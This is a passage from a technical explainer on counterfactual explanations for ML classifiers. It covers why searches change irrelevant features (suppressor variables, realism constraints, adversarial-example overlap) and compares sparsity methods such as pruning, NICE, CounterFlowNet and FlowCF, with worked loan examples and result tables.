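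Raising λ makes the search more likely to stop early. Russell compares the resulting objective to a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary. The search must take small steps to avoid jumping from one side to the other, so it moves slowly along the bottom, where it reduces the distance. Wachter and colleagues and DiCE both use the Adam optimiser, which helps by adjusting the step size for each feature. DiCE also limits the search to 5,000 steps.

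Dandl and colleagues' package uses an evolutionary search instead of following a gradient. By default, it also starts from random values, but it then resets some features at random to their original values and repeats these resets as it recombines and alters the candidates. A feature the model ignores returns to its original value only if a reset happens to select it and the improved candidate survives.

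A search can also get stuck in a local minimum. Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) compared ten methods on four datasets after filling in missing values, in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*. Nine always returned an input with the target decision. Wachter and colleagues' method did so only 84.6% of the time, and Leofante and colleagues attribute the failures to local minima. One of the nine solves nearly the same problem with exact optimisation instead of gradient descent, so the failures come from the optimiser.

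Local minima alone don't explain changes to ignored features. At a local minimum, any feature that the model ignores has its original value, because moving it back always reduces the distance. But a local minimum can involve a larger change than necessary, such as changing features 1, 3 and 4 in the five-feature loan example when changing 1 and 2 would be enough. Russell notes that the objective has only one minimum when the score is linear. If two runs on a linear model give clearly different answers, then, barring ties, at least one stopped too early.

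Ignatiev and colleagues report that their minimal explanations changed 2.5 features on average on the ionosphere dataset, which contains radar measurements, while the implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method changed 29.9. On a biodegradation dataset, the averages were 1.2 and 22.6. The distance, the extreme target and the optimiser could all have contributed to the larger numbers, and it is hard to tell how much each did.

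*FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a similar search with a squared distance changed 61.6 features on average, and attributes this to the lack of a sparsity constraint. But that search followed gradients for only the 20 most important features, so the squared distance can't fully explain the number. Some of the other changes may be left over from the restarts.

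### Few changes, but which ones?

*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) warns that the shortest path across the decision boundary generally changes many variables. That is true of Euclidean distance, and L1 distance improves on it by changing fewer. But minimising L1 distance selects whichever feature changes the score most per unit of distance, whether or not that feature is a sensible reason for the decision. If the bank's model gave a large weight to star signs, L1 could well produce an explanation that changed only the star sign.

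Because of the scaling, a reader also can't tell from the explanation alone why a feature was changed. Wachter and colleagues trained a second network to predict diabetes risk from eight features, and used scaled L1 to find changes that would give each person a risk score of about 0.5. For two of the three people they show, the explanation changed only the insulin level two hours after a test. Insulin may appear because the network relies on it heavily, or because insulin levels vary so much between people that a large change counts as a small distance.

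A rare characteristic has the opposite problem. The distance measure penalises changes to it heavily, so it may not appear in an explanation even when it matters. Only 6% of the people in the law-school data identified as Black, and Russell notes that this made the penalty for changing race very large in the original experiment. If the model had been slightly less biased, the search might always have changed the test score instead, and readers of the explanations would not have seen the bias.

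Russell repeated the experiment with a simpler linear model and asked for several explanations per student. Student 2 had the best grades and test score of the five students, and the model predicted above-average results. According to the nearest explanation, the prediction would have been below average if the student's test score had been 32.3 instead of 48.0. According to the second, it would also have been below average if the student had been Black, with the same grades and test score.

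## How the model and the demand for realism bring in unrelated features

Even a perfect optimiser with a well-chosen distance can return a counterfactual that changes a feature unrelated to the outcome. This can happen because the model depends on that feature, or because the search has to return a realistic case and features tend to change together in real life.

### Suppressor variables

Suppose people with a certain disease tend to have high blood pressure, and the disease is equally common at every age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so the same reading is more worrying at 30 than at 70. A model that predicts the disease from both features does better if it corrects the reading for age. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of a suppressor variable. Age is independent of the disease but helps the model cancel noise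 in the blood pressure reading. If the model flags a 40-year-old, a counterfactual could be a 55-year-old with the same blood pressure.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features:

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The outcome z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The two η terms are normally distributed noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Feature 2 carries no information about the outcome, but it does carry information about the noise in feature 1. The best estimate of that noise is c(s₁/s₂)x₂, and the best possible classifier subtracts it:

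$$f(x) = x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2$$

The classifier predicts 1 when f is positive, and its weights on features 1 and 2 are in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. With c = 0.5 and s₁ = s₂ = 1, the score is x₁ − 0.5x₂. Subtracting 0.5x₂ cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.75 and the error rate from about 16% to 12%, so feature 2 is useful for prediction.

The factual input (−1, 0) scores −1. Under Euclidean distance, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary is proportional to the weights. It adds 0.8 to feature 1 and subtracts 0.4 from feature 2, giving the point (−0.2, −0.4). (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for this point misses the boundary, so these numbers are calculated from their weights.) Feature 2 is independent of the outcome, yet it changes half as much as the informative feature 1. Pruning would not remove the change to feature 2, because both changes are necessary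 to reach the boundary. Undoing the change to feature 2 lowers the score from 0 to −0.2, and undoing the change to feature 1 lowers it to −0.8.

Wilming and colleagues work out only the Euclidean case, but the L1 case is easy to calculate. Minimizing unweighted L1 distance changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight. Here that is feature 1, which rises by 1 while feature 2 stays at 0. If |c·s₁/s₂| is greater than 1, feature 2 has the larger weight and is the only one to change. With c = 0.8, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the search would leave feature 1 at −1 and move feature 2 from 0 to −0.625, so the explanation would consist entirely of a change to a feature unrelated to the outcome.

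Dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation prevents this in the two-feature example, because the signal gives feature 1 extra spread. It may not help when there are more features. Suppose ten features each contain the signal, the same shared noise and some noise of their own, and an eleventh contains only the shared noise. The best classifier averages the ten and subtracts the eleventh, so the eleventh has ten times the weight of any other feature. Unless the shared noise is very small, minimizing the scaled L1 distance would change only the eleventh feature, the suppressor.

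### Two readings of the same change

The patient's counterfactual correctly describes the model, which would not have flagged the patient if the age entered had been 55 and everything else had stayed the same. But a doctor who reads it may wrongly conclude that the disease mostly affects younger people.

Wilming and colleagues warn that a reader could wrongly conclude that feature 2 has "a correlation with or even a causal influence on the classifier decision". They are right that there is no correlation, because the subtraction removes exactly the part of feature 1 that varies with feature 2, leaving the score independent of feature 2 across the population. But changing feature 2 while feature 1 stays fixed can flip the decision, so feature 2 does have a causal influence on the decision, even though it has none on the outcome.

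The counterfactual also fails as a forecast. A patient who ages 15 years will probably also have higher blood pressure, and the model's correction for age will roughly cancel the rise. Haufe and colleagues describe a version of the two-feature example where the cancellation is exact, so no real change in feature 2 would affect the model's output. They add that advice based on a counterfactual may change the model's prediction without changing the outcome, just as treating a symptom may not cure the disease.

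Suppressors also complicate complaints about discrimination. According to Haufe and colleagues, a model may give weight to a protected attribute such as sex only because this removes variation that the attribute causes in other features. A counterfactual that changes the attribute would still be good evidence that two people with otherwise identical records can get different decisions, but it would not show that the model uses the attribute as a sign of the outcome.

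Wilming and colleagues tentatively propose counting a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, which could exclude suppressors. But *cc-Shapley* (2026) objects that testing features one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. In the earlier hallway example, the position of any one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but the three positions together determine it. Suppressors are also informative only in combination with other features. *cc-Shapley* instead identifies suppressors by causal structure, as features connected to the outcome through a variable that both influence. For example, age and the disease both influence blood pressure. Applying this definition requires causal knowledge that a counterfactual search does not have.

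In Wilming and colleagues' analysis, the methods that gave feature 2 no credit all used the correlations in the training data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this approach to non-linear models and reports fewer false positives on a benchmark with known answers. Its method scores feature importance but does not produce counterfactuals. Suppressors also occur in images. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a watermark that overlaps an object. The best model might use the watermark to work out what the object looks like without it.

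### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In one well-known case, an image classifier classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. The usual search for adversarial examples minimises the distance from the original input plus a penalty for missing the target class. Wachter and colleagues search for counterfactuals in the same way, and they call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

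Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, illustrates the difference with a loan application. A counterfactual explanation might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with €5,000 more in salary and one fewer outstanding loan. An adversarial example might be the same application with two more pets than she has. The bank probably won't check the number of pets, and changing it doesn't affect her ability to repay. But if the model relies on the number of pets, the change is necessary for the new decision, so pruning would keep it.

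Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples must be misclassified, but counterfactuals need not be. Freiesleben imagines a classifier that is always right. It has counterfactuals, because one can still find the nearest image that it labels 9 instead of 3, but it has no adversarial examples, because nobody can fool it. Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example need only be close enough for the attacker's purpose. A search that accepts any example that is close enough can leave in changes that made no difference to the classification.

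The first distinction is hard to apply to loans because it requires a true label. Nobody knows whether an invented applicant would have repaid the loan, so there is no way to tell whether the model misclassified her.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compare the two kinds of search mathematically. One attack they study, DeepFool, treats the model as linear near the input and moves the input to where that approximation places the decision boundary. On a linear model, this step is the smallest change measured by squared Euclidean distance, which was derived earlier. For the input (−1, 0) in the suppressor example, DeepFool therefore returns (−0.2, −0.4), the same point as the counterfactual search.

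With squared Euclidean distance and a target on the boundary, at a score of 0, their formulas imply that the counterfactual x′ and DeepFool's point on a linear model differ by

$$\lVert x_{\text{DeepFool}} - x' \rVert = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

Here w is the vector of weights, and the first factor is the distance from the factual input to the boundary. The second shrinks towards zero as λ, the weight on reaching the target, increases. Since Wachter and colleagues' search keeps raising λ, the two methods converge on the same point. (Pawelczyk and colleagues name a finite setting at which the two methods coincide, but their own solution implies that this happens only in the limit.) A second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, also gives the same point if its trade-off constant has the right value. For models that are only roughly linear near the input,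 Pawelczyk and colleagues derive upper bounds on the difference, which get smaller as the original score approaches the target. In their tests on three datasets, no pair differed by more than its bound.

They also ranked the features by how much each method changed them. For neural networks trained on bail and income data, the rankings from Wachter and colleagues' search and the two attacks had average correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. The experiments used Euclidean distance and let every feature change. The methods would probably have looked less alike with an L1 search restricted to a few features.

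Although the searches are similar, they seem to explain loan decisions but not image labels. Wachter and colleagues said this was because work on adversarial examples used unsuitable distances and the altered images were not possible worlds. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Attacks that change a single pixel are as sparse as possible and still explain nothing, and some adversarial images continue to fool classifiers after someone prints and photographs them. Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the features mean. "Your income was too low" is informative because people understand income and its connection with loans, while the redness of one pixel has no such meaning.

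The pets example shows, however, that meaningful features are not enough. Freiesleben also cites attacks on tabular data that deliberately change features experts consider irrelevant, and attributes the trouble with images to the size of the input space. The training images cover a tiny part of that space and the classes lie far apart, so the nearest input with a different label usually falls outside the training data, where the model is unreliable. Such failures are less common with tabular data because they have fewer features and simpler dependencies.

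### How realism adds changes

One response is to accept only counterfactuals that resemble real cases. This requirement does not distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because some adversarial attacks also generate only realistic inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that one such attack and a realistic counterfactual method solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and both can change every feature. Requiring realism also introduces irrelevant changes.

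The invented bank's classifier ignores how long an applicant has lived at her address. Suppose that customers who earn more tend to have lived longer at their address, with a correlation of 0.6 and standard deviations of £15,000 and five years. The applicant earns £30,000 and has been at her address for three years, which is typical for her income. An income of £45,000 is one standard deviation higher, so the typical time at an address is 0.6 of a standard deviation longer, or three more years. A search for the most typical approved customer at that income would therefore return £45,000 and six years. The extra three years are spurious, because the classifier would approve her at £45,000 without them.

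The problem of unrelated changes arises when the search maximises plausibility instead of just requiring a minimum level of it. If both features are normally distributed, nearly a quarter of customers on £45,000 have spent less than three years at their address. A search that only excluded improbable customers could therefore leave the three years unchanged.

Many methods enforce realism with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained on real cases. The encoder compresses an input into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code. The search changes the code until the rebuilt input gets the target decision. Since the decoder produces every feature from the code, a small change to the code can change all of them. The method that Pawelczyk and colleagues analyse also measures distance between codes, so its objective doesn't directly penalise changing a feature. In practice,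 autoencoders don't rebuild their inputs perfectly either, so some features may change even if the code doesn't.

*PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) maximises plausibility directly, by training a network to propose the case that is most probable among approved applicants. The network receives the features that the applicant can't change and summaries of how she compares with approved applicants, and it proposes a value for every other feature. It does not receive her income or debt directly, and high probability alone would not keep the number of changes down, so the training includes two terms that pull the proposals towards her actual values. One penalises the network when the expected number of changes exceeds a budget, and the other rewards confidence in the existing values. Sabu and colleagues report that the results are both sparse and highly plausible.

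### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers who use Shapley values, the shares of credit introduced earlier, also disagree about whether an explanation should include a feature that the model ignores. Calculating a share requires filling in the features whose values are not yet known. The interventional approach fills them in independently of the known features, while the observational approach uses values that normally accompany the known ones, much as a realistic counterfactual would change years at the address along with income.

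*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with a linear model trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional method gave body mass index no credit, while the observational method gave it some because it is correlated with features the model uses.

They argue that the choice between interventional and observational rankings depends on the purpose, and offer two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. Changing the features ranked highest by the interventional method reduced the predicted risk much more. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is how much the score changes when the feature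 moves to its average. In the second experiment, the model was only a means of learning about 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated response to a drug. The observational ranking found more of the 40, because the model had picked only some genes from each correlated group.

The disagreement between the interventional and observational approaches persists. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) supports the interventional side by citing Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who argue that the observational approach confuses association with causation. For the observational side, it cites Aas, Jullum and Løland, who object that the interventional approach tests the model on combinations of values that never occur. Neither approach solves the problem of suppressors, since both generally give some credit to feature 2 in Wilming and colleagues' example.

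If an applicant asks why the bank refused her, Chen and colleagues seem right that the explanation should be true to the model and leave out changes to features the model ignores. Realism is more useful to someone who wants advice about applying again, since the bank may have a different model by then.

### What realism costs and what it gains

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested that possibility on two credit datasets by comparing two methods that look for the smallest change with an autoencoder method that looks for realistic cases. The realistic counterfactuals required larger changes, both in total and in the feature that changed most. But when the researchers replaced the model with others of similar accuracy, the realistic counterfactuals kept the desired decision more often in almost every comparison.

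A possible reason comes from one of the datasets, which has separate counts of payments 30 to 59 days late, 60 to 89 days late, and more than 90 days late. Customers whom the model correctly approved mostly had low counts on all three. The autoencoder method reproduced this pattern, whereas one of the smallest-change methods often left the counts alone or changed only some of them. Lowering all three may be unnecessary to change the current model's decision, and so spurious as an explanation of it, but it can still be sensible advice because another model may rely on a different count.

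A realistic counterfactual can never be closer than the nearest counterfactual overall, since requiring realism only removes candidates. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci also derive that it is at most twice as far away, assuming a perfect autoencoder. That limit cannot hold for every model, because the nearest realistic approval can be any number of times farther away than an unrealistic one. Their distances measure the size of the changes, so they don't directly show how many features changed.

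*FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* calls the trade-off between proximity and plausibility the least resolved part of research on counterfactuals. It reports that its realistic counterfactuals were as close to the original cases as those from NICE, an established method. But NICE also builds its counterfactuals from real cases, so the comparison doesn't show how much closer counterfactuals could be without the demand for realism.

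One can also change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) generates counterfactuals as the model learns and trains it to make them more realistic. This reduced a measure of implausibility by around 10% on three real tabular datasets and had no significant effect on two others. If a model's nearest counterfactuals are already realistic, the search is less likely to need extra changes to make them so.

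### Unjustified counterfactuals

A classifier can also learn small regions in which its decision has no support in the data. Suppose the bank's model refuses people with debts around £7,000 but, through a quirk of training, approves those with debts between £7,300 and £7,400, although the training data contains no borrowers in that range. For an applicant who owes £7,000, a search may well find this region because it is close. The explanation "with £300 more debt you would have got the loan" would be true of the model, and the change would be necessary, but no real case would support it.

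Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such a counterfactual unjustified. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model correctly assigns to the same class, and the model's decision stays the same along the whole path. In practice they check a chain of points, each less than a small distance ε from the next.

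*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) proposes testing whether a counterfactual is close to a real case and, separately, whether it is connected to one. The closeness score is the counterfactual's distance from the nearest correctly classified case in its class, divided by that case's distance from its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one flower in a small dataset, two methods scored 0.82 and 12.98, so the second method's counterfactual was far from any real flower of that class. With a classifier deliberately set up to form pockets, 17.8% of counterfactuals were not connected to any real case.

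Neither test detects unnecessary changes. With the invented bank's linear formula, all approved applicants form a single connected region, so "£45,000 and seven years at the address" counts as justified even though the years have no effect.

To estimate how common pockets are, Laugel and colleagues start from a factual input and find the nearest training case that the model correctly places in another class. They sample many points no further from the input than that case, keep those that the model assigns to the other class, and group them into clusters linked by short steps. A cluster that contains the training case is justified. They then extend the search outwards in shells to see whether the remaining clusters connect to other training cases, and those that never do are unjustified.

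Between 29% and 81% of the test cases had at least one unjustified pocket nearby, depending on the dataset and the model. The highest figure came from a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on data about reoffending. For that model, an average of 26.6% of the sampled points in the other class were unjustified. These rates describe the area around each case and don't measure how often a counterfactual method returns a point in one of these pockets.

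Laugel and colleagues tested that separately, using only cases where at least a quarter of the sampled points in the other class were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals that three methods produced for these cases were justified, depending on the dataset. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% were justified. Failures were therefore uncommon on that data even in these high-risk cases, and they should be rarer still in ordinary ones.

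LORE, which minimised the number of changed features, did at least as well as the other two methods on every dataset. Growing Spheres, which looks for the closest counterfactual in Euclidean distance, never did better than either of the others. In this experiment, changing few features did not make counterfactuals less justified, but staying as close as possible to the original input may have.

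## Penalties, pruning and step-by-step edits

A program can limit the number of changes by penalizing each one during the search, by undoing changes after the search, or by starting from the factual input and adding changes until the decision flips. The methods in this section do this for tabular data. They are approximate and often return a short list of changes, but they can't guarantee that every change is needed.

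### Charging for changes

An ordinary gradient search on the L1 distance steps past the original values, as with the address history that moved between 3.2 and 2.9 years without settling on 3. Soft thresholding fixes this. The program takes a gradient step that considers only the score, which leaves feature i with a change of uᵢ. It then shrinks every change towards zero by a fixed amount τ:

$$\delta_i = \operatorname{sign}(u_i)\,\max(|u_i|-\tau,\ 0)$$

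With τ = 0.3, the program resets a history of 3.2 years to the original value of exactly 3, because the difference is only 0.2. A feature that still has its original value starts to change only if one step on the score would move it by more than τ. If τ is too small, features with little effect also change, and if it is too large, no feature changes and the decision never flips.

L1 takes no account of how many features share the total distance. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, therefore add a count. Among the inputs that get the target decision, they look for the one that minimises

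$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_1+\mu\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_0$$

where the second term counts the changed features and μ is the price of each. With the scaled distances used earlier, clearing the applicant's debt and raising her income to £40,000 cost 1.33, while raising her income alone to £45,000 cost 1.5. Any μ above 0.17 reverses that order, and the search returns the income alone.

A count of changed features has no useful gradient, so Virgolin and Fracaros use a genetic algorithm, CoGS. In each of 100 rounds, it swaps feature values between pairs of its 1,000 candidates, alters some values at random and selects the better candidates. A candidate's loss is half its average distance from the factual input, plus half the share of features it changes, plus 1 if it gets the wrong decision. The unchanged input therefore has a loss of exactly 1. A candidate that flips the decision has a lower loss unless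 it changes every feature by its full range, so the penalty for changing features can't outweigh the penalty for the wrong decision.

Random changes almost never reproduce the applicant's original income exactly, so CoGS copies about two original values into each of its first candidates and relies on swapping values between candidates to combine them. If every copy of an original numeric value disappears from the candidates, the search is unlikely to recover it.

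The size of the penalty for each change is also hard to justify. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, object that such weights are largely arbitrary and that each setting yields only one trade-off. They instead rank the objectives, and their program compares two candidates on the most important one, moving to the next only if the difference is smaller than a tolerance such as 0.01. For the bank's applicant, this would give two changes if distance ranked first, or one if the number of changes did.

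*P2CE* (De Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) leaves the choice to the user. The program adds changes one feature at a time, up to a set limit, and discards results that look like outliers. It returns each remaining option that no other option matches or beats on every criterion. The applicant would see both options and could decide whether a smaller total change is worth a longer list.

### Undoing changes afterwards

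Pruning starts from a finished counterfactual. The program resets one changed feature to its original value and queries the model again. If the model still gives the counterfactual's decision, the feature keeps its original value. Otherwise, the program restores the change. It then tries the next changed feature. One pass needs only one query per change, and the method works with any model.

DiCE needs a step like this because its objective has no term for the number of changes. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) writes out the objective, which rewards the right prediction, closeness to the factual input, and diversity among the counterfactuals returned together. The diversity term can encourage unneeded changes. If two counterfactuals both propose an income of £45,000, changing the years at the address in one of them makes the pair more diverse,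 even though the bank's model does not use that feature.

Mothilal and colleagues therefore trim the results by moving each numeric feature with a small change back towards its original value for as long as the new decision holds. The code documentation, InterpretML's *dice pytorch*, describes a linear search, which moves in small steps up to a limit, and a binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval. Binary search is faster for a feature with a wide range, such as income. The documentation recommends it only if the feature has a monotonic relationship with the predicted outcome, meaning that raising it always moves the prediction in the same direction. Otherwise, a refusal at the midpoint would not rule out an approval nearer the original value.

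A feature that is moved only part of the way back to its original value still counts as changed. The trimming also fails to remove unnecessary changes that are large or that swap one category for another.

The order of pruning affects which irreducible set of changes remains. In the five-feature loan example, trying features 1 to 5 in turn removes the changes to 2 and 5 and leaves {1,3,4}. Trying them in reverse removes the changes to 5, 4 and 3 and leaves {1,2}.

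When a change can hurt as well as help, as in the hallway example, pruning can stop too early. Suppose a lender approves an applicant if c = 1 and a = b. Here a is the address on her application and b is the address in her credit file, with 0 for her old address and 1 for a new one, and c is 1 if she has supplied proof of income. She applies with (0,0,0): her addresses match, but she has supplied no proof. A search returns (1,1,1), which has the new address in both records and the proof of income. Pruning then tries three inputs:

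- Undoing a gives (0,1,1). The addresses differ, so the lender refuses.
- Undoing b gives (1,0,1). The addresses differ again, so the lender refuses.
- Undoing c gives (1,1,0). The proof is missing, so the lender refuses.

Pruning therefore keeps all three changes, and the applicant may conclude that she has to move house. But undoing a and b together gives (0,0,1), which the lender approves. The counterfactual is therefore not irreducible, even though undoing any one change alone would lead to a rejection.

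Testing pairs of changes would solve this case, but if three addresses had to match, the program would have to undo three changes at once. A counterfactual with ten changes has 45 pairs to test, and 1,022 combinations of any size, not counting the one that undoes all ten.

*FASTER-CE* (Sharma, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) tests a single large combination. Its program searches an autoencoder's codes for a counterfactual that changes one chosen feature, but the decoded result may change others too. The program then resets all the others together and queries the model. If the model no longer gives the new decision, the program varies the chosen feature at random to try to recover it. It would find the lender's one-change answer immediately if c were the chosen feature, but it would find nothing with a, because no change to a alone wins approval. Sharma and colleagues warn that the resetting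 takes time and can make the counterfactual less realistic.

### Copying from a real case

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, work in the other direction, adding changes to the factual input. Their program needs the factual input, the training data and the model's scores, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly places in the other class. For this purpose, a different category counts as a distance of 1, and a numeric difference counts as a fraction of the feature's range.
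2. List the features on which this neighbour differs from the factual input.
3. For each feature on the list, try copying in the neighbour's value, and keep the copy that earns the highest reward.
4. If the decision has flipped, stop. Otherwise, remove that feature from the list and repeat step 3.

The program always returns a counterfactual, because in the worst case it copies every feature and ends up at the neighbour, which has the desired decision. If the two cases differ on ten features, it tries at most 55 combinations. For the lender with the matching addresses, it would find the proof of income in the first round, because that is the only feature that wins approval when copied alone.

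NICE has four versions, one of which returns the neighbour unaltered. The sparsity version rewards the gain in score, and the proximity version divides that gain by the distance added. The plausibility version multiplies the gain by the reduction in an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is high for cases unlike the training data. A copied value that moves the score the wrong way and makes the case less realistic still gets a positive reward, because both factors are negative.

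Brughmans and colleagues give an example in which a model uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The factual input is a divorced saleswoman aged 52 who works 60 hours a week and has no capital gains. Her nearest neighbour in the higher-earning class is 54, works 50 hours and has capital gains of $5,178. The sparsity and proximity versions change only her capital gains. The plausibility version also raises her age to 54.

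That age change is spurious because the capital gains flip the decision by themselves. NICE stops as soon as the decision flips, so it must have copied the age first. It never undoes a copy, though a pruning pass at the end would have removed this one. NICE also copies the neighbour's values exactly, so a capital gain of less than $5,178 might have been enough for the woman.

Brughmans and colleagues compared the four versions with six other methods on 40 datasets, using a neural network and a random forest on each. For every case, they ranked the ten methods by how few features each changed. The sparsity version had an average rank of about 1.4 for neural networks and 1.3 for forests. DiCE averaged 3.7 and 4.1, and the unaltered neighbours 5.2 and 4.7. A method that found no counterfactual got the worst rank. This raised DiCE's averages, because it found one for only 70% of cases with neural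 networks and 63% with forests.

The best of the six other methods, with average ranks of 3.2 and 3.3, uses the same greedy procedure but copies in average or most common values. It succeeded in 78% and 72% of cases. It can fail when even a case made up entirely of these values gets the original decision. NICE avoids this problem by copying from a case known to have the other decision.

### Training a network to make the edits

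Some newer methods train a network once and then use it to explain any number of cases, instead of running a new search for each. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that builds a counterfactual one edit at a time. The network receives the original input and the target class, picks a feature and then a new value for it, and either makes another edit or stops. A mask prevents it from changing features that the user has ruled out or that it has already changed.

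CounterFlowNet is a generative flow network, which learns to produce each possible result with a probability proportional to its reward. It therefore produces good counterfactuals often, but its results still vary. It generates ten counterfactuals for each case and discards any that the model being explained doesn't place in the target class.

The reward multiplies four factors, for validity, closeness, plausibility and sparsity:

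$$R = R_v^{\lambda_v}\,R_d^{\lambda_d}\,R_p^{\lambda_p}\,R_s^{\lambda_s}, \qquad R_s = e^{-\max(k-1,\,0)}$$

Here k is the number of changed features, so only changes after the first reduce the reward. Furman and colleagues multiply the factors so that a candidate must do well on all of them, but they give partial credit for validity to guide the network towards the decision boundary. With two classes, the validity factor is 2p − ε, limited to between 0 and 1, where p is the model's probability for the target class and ε is a small margin.

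This partial credit can give a candidate that doesn't flip the decision a higher reward than one that does. In most of the experiments on mixed data, ε was 0.1, the weight on validity was 1, and the weight on sparsity was 0.8, with only categorical changes counted. Other factors being equal, a candidate that changes one category and reaches a probability of 0.3 then scores 0.5, while one that changes two and flips the decision with a probability of 0.6 scores 0.45.

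Furman and colleagues compared CounterFlowNet with DiCE, C-CHVAE and DiCoFlex on five datasets that have both numeric and categorical features. C-CHVAE searches an autoencoder's codes, and DiCoFlex is a network that generates several counterfactuals at once. The table gives the average number of features changed, calculated from the shares they report. It leaves out numeric changes of less than 5% of a feature's range.

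| Dataset (number of features) | CounterFlowNet | DiCE | C-CHVAE | DiCoFlex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (12) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| Bank marketing (16) | 4.7 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 10.3 |
| Credit card default (23) | 5.0 | 11.3 | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| Give Me Some Credit (9) | 3.4 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Lending Club (12) | 4.0 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 10.6 |

CounterFlowNet changed the fewest features on every dataset except the first. Its advantage comes from the numeric features, since DiCE changed fewer categorical features on all five datasets. The other methods' counterfactuals were all valid, while 96% of CounterFlowNet's were valid on credit card default, 94% on Lending Club and 100% on the rest. In a separate test on four datasets with numeric features grouped into four bins, CounterFlowNet left 55% to 71% of features unchanged, and at least 99% of its counterfactuals were valid. A random-search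 version of DiCE left 66% to 89% unchanged and its counterfactuals were all valid, but they were much more alike.

A counterfactual that changes only a few features can still include strange changes. Furman and colleagues give the example of a 45-year-old borrower whom a model rates as high risk. In one counterfactual with a low-risk rating, the borrower is 56, has one fewer credit line, and has two more payments that were 30 to 59 days late and three more that were 60 to 89 days late. Either the added late payments lowered the predicted risk in this case, or the other changes lowered it despite them. Undoing the late payments would show which is true, but CounterFlowNet doesn't include that test.

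Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026), in *FlowCF*, aim for numeric features that stay exactly the same. They first train a network F to move cases towards the target class, using pairs that match each factual input with one of its ten nearest cases in that class. F changes every feature. They then train a second network to give each feature a gate g between 0 and 1:

$$x'_i = (1-g_i)\,x_i + g_i\,F_i(x)$$

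A gate of 0 keeps the original value and a gate of 1 applies the whole change. During training, the gates can take any value between 0 and 1, because a gradient search can't learn a strict yes or no. The training penalises open gates, large changes and failures to flip the decision. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi then fix the gates and retrain F to make smaller changes through those still open. When the program produces an explanation, it rounds the gates to 0 or 1, which gives the exact zeros.

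Panagiotou and Ntoutsi argue that neither an L1 term nor pruning leaves a numeric feature exactly unchanged. That is too strong, because soft thresholding can do so and so can resetting a feature completely. In practice, though, the established methods they tested changed nearly every numeric feature. These are averages over six datasets, four of which have categorical features:

| Method | Valid | Numeric features changed | Categorical features changed |
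|---|---|---|---|
| FlowCF | 93.9% | 28.7% | 39.4% |
| DiCE | 100% | 89.3% | 14.5% |
| DiCoFlex | 100% | 95.3% | 41.1% |
| C-CHVAE | 90.0% | 100% | 19.6% |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 86.3% | 100% | not changed |

The comparison counts even a tiny numeric difference as a change, which favors a method designed to produce exact zeros. An explanation with fewer numeric changes isn't always shorter overall. Judging by the shares, FlowCF changed about 4.9 of the 12 features in the Adult income data and DiCE about 3.2, because FlowCF changed nearly half of the categorical features. On the other three mixed datasets, FlowCF changed fewer features in total than DiCE.

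FlowCF's validity fell to 84% on the credit card default dataset. It learns from a stand-in network trained to imitate the real model, and it never queries the real model when producing an explanation. That makes it fast, but someone has to check afterwards whether each counterfactual changes the real model's decision. The sparsity figures cover only valid counterfactuals, so they exclude the cases where FlowCF failed, which may have needed more changes.

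### Fragility

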